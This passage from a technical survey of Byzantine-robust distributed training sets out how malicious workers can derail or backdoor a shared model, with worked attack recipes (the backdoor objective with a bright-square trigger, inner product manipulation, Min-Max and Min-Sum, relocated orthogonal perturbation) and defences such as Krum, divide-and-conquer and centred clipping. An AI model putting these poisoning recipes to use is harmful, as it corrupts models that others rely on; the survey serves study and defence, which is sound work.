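A plain average multiplies the attackers' shift by their share of the workers. On MNIST, 12 attackers among 51 workers each shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by about 0.24 × 1.5, or 0.36 standard deviations. Krum selects a single vector, so when it selects a bad one, the other vectors don't dilute the error. Rules that keep the values around the median can also give the Byzantine values more weight than an average would, because they discard many honest values and keep the attackers' cluster.

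This advantage lasts only while every attacker keeps its shift small, because a single Byzantine worker that sends an arbitrary vector can set a plain average to any value. Baruch and colleagues propose a hybrid attack for cases where the attacker doesn't know the server's rule. One Byzantine worker sends a vector designed to break an average, and the others send the small shift. A robust rule would discard the large vector, but the small shifts would still distort its result.

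### Planting a backdoor

An attacker can use the same freedom to add a backdoor instead of ruining the model. Baruch and colleagues consider this the more useful goal, because the owner of a failing model will notice and may start removing workers. One reviewer replied that a company might gain from ruining a competitor's training run.

For a backdoor, the attacker looks for the most useful vector within the permitted range instead of going to its edge. Starting from the estimated mean of the workers' parameters, it trains a copy of the model to minimise

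α · (loss on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · Σⱼ ( (newⱼ − oldⱼ) / (zσⱼ) )².

The first term trains the copy to give the attacker's chosen answers. The second penalises changes in each parameter relative to the permitted range, so the same change incurs a smaller penalty in a parameter on which honest workers disagree more. Afterwards the attacker clips any parameter still outside μⱼ ± zσⱼ, and all its workers send the result.

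In these experiments, 12 of 51 workers were Byzantine and both α and z were 0.2. This z is below the limit in both formulas, unlike the shifts in the convergence experiments. In the simpler test, the attacker wanted the models to give one particular training image a wrong label, and they gave it that label more than 95% of the time. Ordinary accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR10, the drop ranged from 1.2 points for averaging to 5.4 for Bulyan.

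In the other test, the attacker wanted the model to assign label 0 to any image with a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in its upper left corner. In every round, the attacker trained on 1,000 random images with this square added.

| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR10 | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
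| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, nobody monitoring accuracy would have noticed the backdoor. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points under the robust rules, which an owner training a new model might accept, not knowing what accuracy to expect. The plain average again resisted the attack best, because it diluted the attackers' pull in each coordinate to less than 0.05 standard deviations. The backdoor's 7.3% success rate under the plain average on CIFAR10 is no better than chance, since a tenth of the images already belong to class 0.

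A stronger attack reversed this result. On MNIST with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the average kept 95.6% ordinary accuracy while the backdoor worked every time. The other rules lost more accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Does the attack contradict the theorems?

Krum and Bulyan both failed, even though they came with proofs that training converges despite Byzantine workers. The proofs allow Byzantine vectors of any size, chosen by an attacker who sees every honest gradient and is therefore stronger than one who sees only its own data. Baruch and colleagues attribute the failures to existing defences assuming that attackers must make large changes. That describes the intuition behind the defences and the attacks used to test them, but the theorems don't make this assumption.

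Both rules tolerate 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, so the number of Byzantine workers does not explain the failure either. The illustration with 24 of 50 is just outside Krum's range, but it was not a convergence experiment. Baruch and colleagues also divided one training set among the workers, as the theorems assume.

The noise condition was the premise that failed. For 51 workers and f = 12, Krum's theorem requires the noise in an honest gradient to be less than about 1/23 of the gradient's length. Each MNIST worker used 83 examples per gradient. If the noise at that batch size were only as large as the gradient, a worker would need about 46,000 examples per gradient to meet the condition. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images evenly gives each worker fewer than 1,200.

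El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, checked the condition while reproducing this attack and another. They used the same MNIST network and 51 workers, and also a larger network for CIFAR-10. Krum's condition never held in 394 of the 400 attacked training runs. In the other six, neither Krum's condition nor the milder one for the median held for more than 4 of 3,000 steps. The honest variance was often at least ten times too large for every rule they studied.

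Measurements taken during an attack could exaggerate the problem, because a damaged model might produce unusual gradients. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, instead measured correct gradients over the first 100 steps of training at several batch sizes. With 18 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, Multi-Krum's theorem allows noise of up to about 8% of the gradient's length. Even with batches of 256 examples, the gradients were noisier than that. A rule that averages the most compact group of n − f vectors has a looser condition. The gradients met it at a batch size of 128 for f = 1, but not even at 256 for f = 5. The paper acknowledges that its measurements come from one model and dataset.

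*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but nobody has shown it to be necessary, so a rule that fails the condition may or may not withstand attacks. Baruch and colleagues showed that such a rule can fail badly against an attacker that needs little knowledge or computation.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since it amounted to saying that defences do not work when their assumptions fail. The NeurIPS summary review also asked for a clearer threat model, because the attacked methods might still be robust in their original setting. The objection is logically correct but understates the result, because even a sound theorem gives an operator little protection when its condition almost never holds in ordinary training.

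### Errors that the guarantees permit

The definition of the robustness coefficient κ includes no condition on gradient noise that could fail. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* stresses that its related criterion can hold however the workers' gradients are distributed. Guarantees of this form held throughout the attack because they allow the error it causes.

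On the seven workers, Krum's squared error is 0.27², or 1.36 times the honest variance. Krum's κ for n = 7 and f = 2 is at least 1.5, so worse errors are possible. In the MNIST experiment, a vector shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate has a squared error of 2.25 times the honest variance. This is about a quarter of the proven bound for Krum with 51 workers and f = 12, which is 8.7 times the honest variance. Bulyan's guarantee that each coordinate stays within about the honest spread also allows a shift of this size.

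A permitted error does harm when it points the same way in every round. Suppose Krum always returns the true gradient g plus the attackers' shift. The parameters stop moving when the two cancel, which requires g to have the same length as the shift, z · √d · σ. In the running example, training would stop where the true gradient is 0.27 instead of zero, provided the noise stayed the same. Krum's convergence theorem allows training to stop anywhere in a flat region that, for 51 workers with f = 12, extends to gradients of length 23.5 · √d · σ. With z = 1.5, the attack's stopping point is well inside that region. For a neural network, the region can contain nearly useless models.

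A convergence theorem does not rule out a backdoor, even if it guarantees that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Such theorems concern the loss on ordinary training data, and a model can have almost the lowest possible loss on that data while assigning the attacker's chosen label to images with a bright square in the corner.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* draws a stronger conclusion, that no memoryless rule can stop the attack because the Byzantine values look statistically normal within a single round. The values do look normal in any one coordinate, but it is less clear that whole vectors do, because honest noise in a large model rarely shifts every parameter in the same direction, and 12 identical vectors are conspicuous. A spectral filter like the one in the previous section would find the shared shift if honest noise were spread evenly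 over many directions, but if the noise were concentrated in a few directions, attackers could hide the shift there. Baruch and colleagues did not test such a filter.

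## Attacks computed against a chosen rule

In "A Little Is Enough", the attackers send the same vector whatever rule the server uses. Attackers who know the rule can do more damage by calculating which vectors it lets through and sending the most harmful one. This is called an adaptive attack. A defence tested only against older attacks may look much stronger than it is.

### Reversing the direction of descent

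A small step of SGD lowers the loss only if the server's output has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that an output can lie close to the honest average v̄ and still not meet this condition. In their attack, inner product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends −ε · v̄, with ε > 0.

Whether an attack can reverse the update depends on how large the gradient is compared with the spread of the honest values. All five honest values in the running example are positive, so no attack can make the median negative. But the gradient shrinks as training goes on, while the noise remains. If the honest values fall to −0.25, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, their spread is unchanged and their average is 0.07. If both attackers then send −10, the median is −0.05. Its error is 0.12, the same as before, but the parameter now moves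 in the wrong direction.

Xie and colleagues analyse the worst case for the median, n = 2f + 1. If the attackers' values in some coordinate are all below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. Among k numbers with standard deviation s, the smallest is always at least s/√(k − 1) below the mean. With k = n − f honest workers, the median is therefore negative whenever the honest average is positive but smaller than

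s / √(n − f − 1).

For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this is 0.29 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the smallest of the 13 honest values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attack can reverse much larger gradients.

The paper's theorem uses the true gradient and standard deviation instead of estimates from the received values, and in that form it does not hold for every kind of noise. For example, a gradient coordinate that is 0 for 99% of mini-batches and 1 for the rest meets the theorem's condition, but its honest values are never negative, so the median cannot be negative either.

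The attackers need a small ε against Krum, because the attack works only if Krum selects one of their vectors. The paper gives an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22. Three attackers send −0.1. Each value's score is the sum of the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. An attacker's score is 0.0244, since two of its neighbours are identical to it. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. If the attackers sent −2.2 instead, Krum would return 0.14.

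A rough calculation for a large model shows where the limit lies. Take 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, and let G be the squared length of the true gradient and D that of the noise in an honest vector. A Byzantine vector has ten identical neighbours and two honest ones, each at a squared distance of about D + (1 + ε)²G. An honest vector has twelve neighbours at about 2D, unless the Byzantine vectors are closer. Krum therefore selects a Byzantine vector as long as

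(1 + ε)² · G < 11 · D.

If the noise is as long as the gradient, ε can be as large as 2.3. For ε = 10, the noise must be more than 3.3 times as long as the gradient. The formal theorem is more restrictive. It assumes that each honest vector's distance from the average is at most the average's length, and it then requires at least 39 workers for ε = 1 and 1,767 for ε = 0.1.

### The test with 25 workers

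Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and mini-batches of 50 images, and began the attack only after training had made some progress. They used the most attackers each rule allows, 12 for the median and 11 for Krum.

| Rule | Training failed | Training stalled | Training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | ε = 0.1 and 10 | ε = 0 | ε = −10 |
| Krum | ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | – | ε = 10 |

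With ε = −10 the attackers push in the direction of the true gradient, so the median's success there is expected. Training stalls at ε = 0 because the attackers send zeros. When 12 of 25 workers send the same number, that number is the median in every coordinate where at least one honest value lies on each side of it, so most of the update becomes zero.

The paper also explains why earlier tests had missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled up to a large length, which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues used wrong labels, which probably produced Byzantine values on both sides of the honest ones.

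Xie and colleagues propose that the expected output of a Byzantine-tolerant rule should have a nonnegative inner product with the true gradient. They present this as a revision of earlier definitions, which they say bound only a distance. However, condition (i) of Blanchard and colleagues' definition already required a positive inner product. Krum's theorem guarantees this only under its noise condition. The new criterion is weaker than condition (i), since a rule that always returned zero would satisfy it.

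### Maximising the deviation

Inner product manipulation fixes the form of the malicious vector in advance. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead pose the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem, which the attacker solves again in every round. Their workers send updated models, which for these rules is equivalent to sending gradients. Let w be the model the server would compute without an attack and w′ the model it computes under attack. The vector s contains 1 for each parameter that would have increased and −1 for each that would have decreased. The attacker chooses its f vectors to maximise

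sᵀ(w − w′),

where w′ has to be the output of the server's rule on the honest and malicious vectors together.

For Krum, the attacker sends the current model minus λs, where s contains the sign of each parameter's change without the attack. It looks for the largest λ at which Krum still selects this vector by starting from an upper bound and halving λ until Krum selects it. The attacker's other workers send near-copies of the vector to lower its score. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker does best by sending, for each parameter, any value beyond the honest workers' range, on the side opposite to the change that would occur without the attack.

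The attacker may know all the honest workers' models (full knowledge) or only the models its own machines would have sent if they were honest (partial knowledge). With partial knowledge, it treats the models it knows as a sample and attacks the trimmed mean by sending values three to four standard deviations from the sample mean. If there are 80 honest workers and their values are normally distributed, the attacker's values lie beyond all the honest ones with a probability of about 90% or more.

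Fang and colleagues used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The table gives error rates for a neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum again does worst. An attack built for Krum also raised Bulyan's error from 14% to 38% with logistic regression, a simpler model.

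The direction of the deviation mattered more than its size. When the attackers maximised the size without regard to sign, the error of logistic regression under the trimmed mean was 10%, no worse than without an attack. When they pushed against the intended change in every round, the error rose to 52%.

The attacks also worked better when the attacker knew the aggregation rule. With partial knowledge, the attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%, and the attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%.

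Plain averaging did badly here, unlike in "A Little Is Enough", because the attack uses extreme values. In a smaller experiment with 6,000 training images, the trimmed-mean attack with full knowledge raised the error under averaging from 10% to 69%, compared with 32% under the trimmed mean and 21% under the median.

Fang and colleagues argue that the theoretical error rates still hold during their attacks because such rates ignore constant factors. That is true of the theory in general, but their main experiments also broke one of its assumptions. Yin and colleagues' theorems require all workers to draw from the same distribution, whereas Fang and colleagues sent half of each digit's images to one group of workers. More uneven data generally made the attacks stronger.

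### Pushing a harmful direction as far as the rule allows

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simplified the problem further. The attacker fixes a harmful direction p and searches for a single number γ. Every Byzantine worker sends

honest average + γ · p,

and the attacker chooses γ to move the server's output as far as possible from the honest average. Against Krum, this means the largest γ for which Krum selects a malicious vector. Against Multi-Krum, all f malicious vectors must enter the selection, which leaves fewer places for honest ones. Fang and colleagues' search stops at the first λ that Krum accepts, whereas this one moves up and down in ever smaller steps until it finds the limit.

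The attacker tries three directions: the reversed average of the honest gradients, the reversed signs of that average, and the negative of the standard deviation in each coordinate. Their effects differ greatly. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the direction based on standard deviations reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for the reversed average. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed average improved the model. To choose a direction, the attacker simulates a small federated system on its own machines and picks the one that does the most damage there.

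Min-Max and Min-Sum are versions of the attack for an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule. They rely on most robust rules discarding vectors that are far from the others.

- **Min-Max** takes the largest γ for which the malicious vector's distance to every honest vector is no greater than the largest distance between two honest vectors.
- **Min-Sum** takes the largest γ for which the malicious vector's squared distances to the honest vectors add up to no more than the largest such sum for any honest vector.

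Such a sum depends only on the distance from the mean, so Min-Sum lets the malicious vector be as far from the honest average as the farthest honest vector is. On the seven workers, the farthest honest value is 1.4, which is 0.38 above the average, so a downward attack sends 0.64. Min-Max sends 0.7, because the two most distant honest values are 0.7 apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter attack, but in this example it allows a larger deviation than Min-Max. In both cases Krum returns 0.7, which is 1.38 honest standard deviations below the average.

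Their main experiments used equally distributed data, with 20% of the workers Byzantine. The next table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for Alexnet on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers. The attackers see all honest gradients, and "tailored" means they also know the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | "A Little Is Enough" | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
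|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack reduces Krum's accuracy to 9.9%, the level of guessing. But the two attacks that ignore the rule do nearly as much damage in several rows, so keeping the rule secret would protect the server only a little. Hiding the honest gradients does not help much here either. An attacker who knew the rule but had only its own machines' data still lowered accuracy by 35.3 points for Multi-Krum and 45.0 points for the trimmed mean.

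The damage varies greatly between tasks. On MNIST, the median lost at most 4.4 points to any of these attacks. It lost only 1.7 points to Fang and colleagues' attack, far less than in their own tests with uneven data.

*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum are ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server has no defence. It notes that earlier tests usually had workers send gradients, or updates from only a few training steps. Min-Sum's distance limit could explain why it fails. Attackers who use the reversed average send a negative multiple of the honest average. If 20% of the workers are Byzantine, the multiple must exceed four in size to reverse the direction of a plain average, which puts the malicious vector more than five times the honest average's length away from that average. Min-Sum allows this only if some honest vector is at least as far from the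 average. Honest updates may be too similar for that when each worker takes many local steps.

The Byzantine workers coordinate in all these attacks, usually by sending identical or nearly identical vectors. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack on robust federated classifiers that needs no collusion.

### A defence that the attackers could ignore

Fang and colleagues also proposed defences that give the server a small validation set (100 images in their tests). For each worker, the server computes the aggregate with and without that worker's vector and compares the results on the validation images. It removes the f vectors that most increase either the error rate or the loss, then aggregates the rest with a robust rule.

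Removal by loss brought the trimmed mean's error under the attack designed for it from 23% back down to 12%. Krum's error under the attack designed for Krum was still 58% with this filter. The attackers in these tests optimised against the underlying rules and did not account for the new filter.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed a crude attack that takes account of the filter. All the Byzantine workers send enormous vectors. The robust rule excludes these from both aggregates that the server compares, so each malicious vector appears to do no more harm than an honest one, and the filter keeps some of them. In their experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8% to 10.5%.

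They call such defences fundamentally broken, but the result seems to depend on what the server does with the surviving vectors. Their description implies that the server averages them. In Fang and colleagues' work, the server applied a robust rule again, and the trimmed mean would remove enormous vectors at that stage.

### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer, is a spectral filter simple enough for large models. The server does the following:

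1. It picks a random subset of the coordinates, 10,000 in the experiments, and subtracts the mean of the received vectors.
2. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and squares each vector's component along it.
3. It drops the f vectors with the largest results.
4. It may repeat this with other random coordinates. Finally, it averages the vectors that survived every time.

By the supporting lemma, honest and malicious vectors are separable along that direction if their means are far enough apart. With 20% of the workers Byzantine, the required distance is about 5.5 standard deviations, measured along the direction of greatest variance. The lemma does not cover smaller shifts, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the malicious vectors that got past the defense in their experiments did little harm.

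The defence was tested with an attack designed specifically against it. The attacker knows the algorithm and every honest gradient, but not the random coordinates, and looks for the largest γ at which the defence keeps all f malicious vectors. The table gives the greatest loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Divide-and-conquer, other attacks | Divide-and-conquer, attack designed for it | Best earlier defence |
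|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Alexnet | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The attack designed for the defence did the most damage on every dataset and nearly doubled the loss on two of them. Divide-and-conquer still performed much better than the other defences on CIFAR-10.

These figures are only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, because the attack requires every malicious vector to survive the filter. An attacker could defeat this filter by letting it remove one of them. Suppose the model in the running example has a second parameter, for which the honest workers send 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and 0. One attacker sends 1.02 for the first parameter and 10,000 for the second. The other sends −10 and 0. The 10,000 makes the direction of greatest variance point almost exactly along the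 second parameter, where the other attacker's 0 is close to the honest values. The server drops the first attacker's vector and that of the honest worker that sent −0.2. It then averages 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −10 for the first parameter and gets −1.2, although the honest average is 1.02.

If the decoy is large enough, the accomplice can send any value, so this version of the filter has no finite robustness coefficient. Drawing new random coordinates does not help if the decoy is far away in every coordinate. CAF, the filter described earlier, recalculates the direction after reducing the decoy's weight, and would find the accomplice next.

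Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a different failure on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each worker holds one person's writing. When the attackers knew the honest gradients, the Min-Sum attack reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. When they did not, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 12.7 points. The honest gradients point in many directions, so a malicious shift does not stand out.

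### SpectralKrum's account of its own failures

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent spectral defence, builds on the observation that successive honest updates tend to stay near a low-dimensional subspace. The server estimates this subspace from its last 50 aggregates, projects the new vectors onto it and applies Krum's scores there to select n − f − 2 of them. It then discards any selected vector with an unusually large component outside the subspace and averages the rest.

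The tests used CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, ten workers per round and two attackers. Two of the attacks targeted spectral defences. In "adaptive-steer", the attackers estimate the space from the models the server broadcasts, project a harmful direction into it and keep the remainder just below the server's threshold. In "buffer-drift", they add a slowly growing shift so that the stored aggregates gradually move towards it. The table gives accuracy averaged over all training rounds.

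| Rule | No attack | Adaptive-steer | Buffer-drift | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 39.0% |
| Divide-and-conquer variant | 51.6% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 50.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 51.0% | 47.5% | 50.4% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 55.8% |

Tripathi and colleagues say that SpectralKrum provides no consistent advantage when malicious updates stay inside the space it estimates, as they do when attackers use wrong labels or shift updates by a few standard deviations. The filter measures only the part of an update that lies outside this space, so it cannot detect these attacks. The same applies to backdoors, and the paper concludes that no defence based on aggregation alone can fully stop well-made ones.

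In the paper's results for the two targeted attacks, SpectralKrum did worse than the divide-and-conquer variant on both and was level with Multi-Krum on one, although the paper claims that it matches or exceeds the two rules. SpectralKrum did better under five of the six attacks than under no attack, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. It was also the slowest rule tested, at about 1.3 seconds per round, compared with 0.17 for the divide-and-conquer variant.

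The code must also differ from the method as described. With the stated settings, the server trims its 50 stored aggregates to 40, which cannot provide the 50 independent directions it then needs. According to the text, it should fall back on the coordinate-wise median in that case, but the reported results differ from the median's.

SpectralKrum faced attacks designed with spectral defences in mind, unlike Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in their first tests. But Tripathi and colleagues concede that their attackers were static, and that one who tracked the server's estimate in real time might do more damage. They also left out Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on divide-and-conquer, on the grounds that it needs unrealistic coordination between workers, although the malicious workers in that attack all send the same vector.

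## Using each worker's past gradients

An error that looks normal in one round can stand out over many. Suppose honest noise in some coordinate has standard deviation σ, and a Byzantine worker shifts that coordinate by 0.3σ every round. Over T rounds, the shift adds up to 0.3Tσ, but the noise partly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only √T · σ.

| Rounds | Standard deviation of summed noise | Summed shift |
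|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 0.3σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 30σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | 3,000σ |

A model's parameters are also sums of updates, so a steady shift damages the model in the same way. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed this with the attack from "A Little Is Enough", often called the variance attack. In its usual form, the attack defeated the trimmed mean. When the attackers reversed the sign of the shift every other round, training converged normally, although each shift was as large as before. The spread among honest workers' gradients changes slowly during training, so the usual attack's shifts in successive rounds have a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical directions.

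### Why the server must know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot overcome such attacks, however long training lasts. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the vectors within each round are shuffled among the workers. Every memoryless rule in the previous sections has this property, as does an algorithm that remembers its own past outputs but not which worker sent which vector.

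For any permutation-invariant algorithm, there is a training problem on which the output xₜ after t rounds satisfies

E[Q(xₜ)] − Q(x*) ≥ constant · δσ²/μ.

Here Q is the cost function, x* is its minimum, δ = f/n is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, and σ² is the largest variance an honest gradient may have. The theorem assumes that Q is strongly convex with parameter μ, so its curvature is at least μ everywhere. It also assumes that the honest gradients are independent and unbiased, that all workers share the same cost function, and that f ≥ 4(1 + ln t).

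The proof compares two problems with a single parameter x. Let p = δ/6.

- **Noisy problem.** All workers are honest. Each sends μx − σ/√p with probability p and μx otherwise. The true gradient is μx − σ√p, so the minimum is at σ√p/μ.
- **Noiseless problem.** Every honest worker sends exactly μx, so the minimum is at 0. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw at random how many outlying values the noisy problem would have produced. That many of them send μx − σ/√p, and the others send μx.

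If the number drawn is at most f, the server receives the same values in both problems, apart from their order. A permutation-invariant algorithm therefore produces the same output for both, and no output is close to both minima. The best compromise is the point halfway between them, where the loss is δσ²/(48μ) above its minimum in either problem.

For example, with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, an average of two workers per round send the outlying value, which is about 5 below the others. The minima are at 1.98 and 0, and the best compromise, 0.99, has an excess loss of 0.049, which more rounds do not reduce. With μ = 0.01, the excess loss would be 0.49.

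In this example, the imitation would almost certainly last for 10,000 rounds, although the theorem guarantees it only for a short time. The theorem would require at least 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds because it relies on a crude estimate of how often the attackers would need more than f outlying values. An exact calculation with 51 workers shows that they would need more than 12 such values in only about 6 of every 100 million rounds.

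Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a fixed error remains on a problem constructed for the proof, though they describe the result as showing that attackers can make such algorithms diverge. Larger mini-batches reduce this error by reducing σ².

A server that knows which worker sent each value can distinguish the two problems by counting how often each worker sends the outlying value. Over 1,000 rounds of the noisy problem, each of the 51 workers sends it about 39 times. Over the same number of rounds of the noiseless problem, each Byzantine worker sends it about 167 times and honest workers never send it.

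This only works if the same workers stay Byzantine. If attackers could control a different random group each round, every worker would again send the outlying value about 39 times, and the record would contain no useful information. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes it harder for an attacker to pose as several new workers. Memoryless rules need only a limit on the number of Byzantine workers per round, and *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* acknowledges that this is in theory a stronger guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove such a guarantee for the geometric median, but it too leaves an error that further rounds do not remove.

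### Worker momentum

Momentum is a standard technique in ordinary training, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues have every honest worker i keep its own running average and send that to the server in place of its latest gradient gᵢ(t):

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1), starting from mᵢ(0) = 0.

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. The server applies a robust rule to the vectors mᵢ(t). It doesn't need to store past gradients, because each honest worker's vector already includes that worker's history.

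If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of mᵢ settles at

σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

This is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. Averaging does not reduce a constant shift, however. In the running example, β = 0.9 would reduce the honest standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.053, so the attackers' value of 0.75 would be 5.1 standard deviations from the honest average instead of 1.17. To stay within 1.17 standard deviations, the attackers could shift their values by only 0.06 instead of 0.27.

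Momentum can also help meet the noise conditions of the older theorems. In the earlier example, where Krum's condition required a mini-batch 551 times as large, a β of about 0.9964 reduces the variance by the same factor without a larger mini-batch. But momentum then averages over roughly the last 280 rounds, so it estimates the current gradient well only if the gradient has changed little in that time.

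The convergence theorem therefore makes 1 − β proportional to the learning rate and reduces both as the planned number of rounds T increases. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the true gradient is of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ).

This error goes to zero as T grows, unlike the error of a permutation-invariant algorithm. Training is slower, though, because 1/n + δ is f + 1 times as large as 1/n. With f = 12, reaching the same gradient length takes about 13 times as many rounds as it would without Byzantine workers.

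With a robust rule, it matters that the workers compute the momentum, because momentum on the server only smooths the output after the attackers have already biased it. The server could compute it with the same result if the rule were plain averaging.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) tested momentum at the workers in 736 training configurations, with two attacks, six defences and five runs per configuration. In all cases where an attack had lowered the highest accuracy reached in training by at least 20%, momentum raised that accuracy, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. Because these results use the highest accuracy, they do not show whether accuracy fell later in training.

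### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new aggregation rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each worker can pull the output away from a central vector v. The server starts with v equal to the previous round's aggregate and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server keeps the full offset from v for any vector within distance τ of v and shortens longer offsets to length τ, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n. It can repeat the calculation from the new v, but runs one step by default. The amount of computation grows linearly with n.

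In the running example with two attackers at −10, suppose the last aggregate was 0.9 and τ = 0.5. The honest offsets are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the server shortens each attacker's offset to −0.5. The offsets sum to −0.4, so the output is 0.9 − 0.4/7, or about 0.84. If the workers kept sending the same values, the output would settle at 0.80, which is further from the honest average of 1.02 than the median of 0.90 is.

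The robustness theorem requires the fraction of Byzantine workers, δ, to be at most 0.1, so it covers 5 Byzantine workers out of 51 but not two out of seven. Its bound on the squared error contains the term 4,000 · δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For 5 of 51 workers, this term is about 392ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* criticises the low limit on δ and the requirement that the server know the variance of the gradients in advance.

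In experiments, the rule did much better than these bounds suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of which used the variance attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. They report these results only as curves, but Özfatura and colleagues repeated the test in a similar setting and give final accuracies.

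| Accuracy under the variance attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

Most of the protection came from momentum. Without it, centred clipping did worse than the trimmed mean, and at β = 0.99 it did better by less than two points. The lower bound is consistent with this, because centred clipping on raw gradients keeps only the last aggregate and is therefore permutation-invariant.

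### Attacking the clipping centre

Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping looked so robust because earlier attacks targeted the wrong point. The variance attack places its vectors near the current honest average, while the server clips around the previous aggregate. An attacker can compute that aggregate by dividing the difference between two successive models by the learning rate.

Their attack, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, works as follows:

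1. The attacker mixes 90% of the last aggregate with 10% of the current honest average to get a target vector.
2. It takes a vector of ones, removes the part that points along the target and scales the rest to length 1. The result is perpendicular to the target.
3. Every Byzantine worker sends the last aggregate plus this perpendicular vector.

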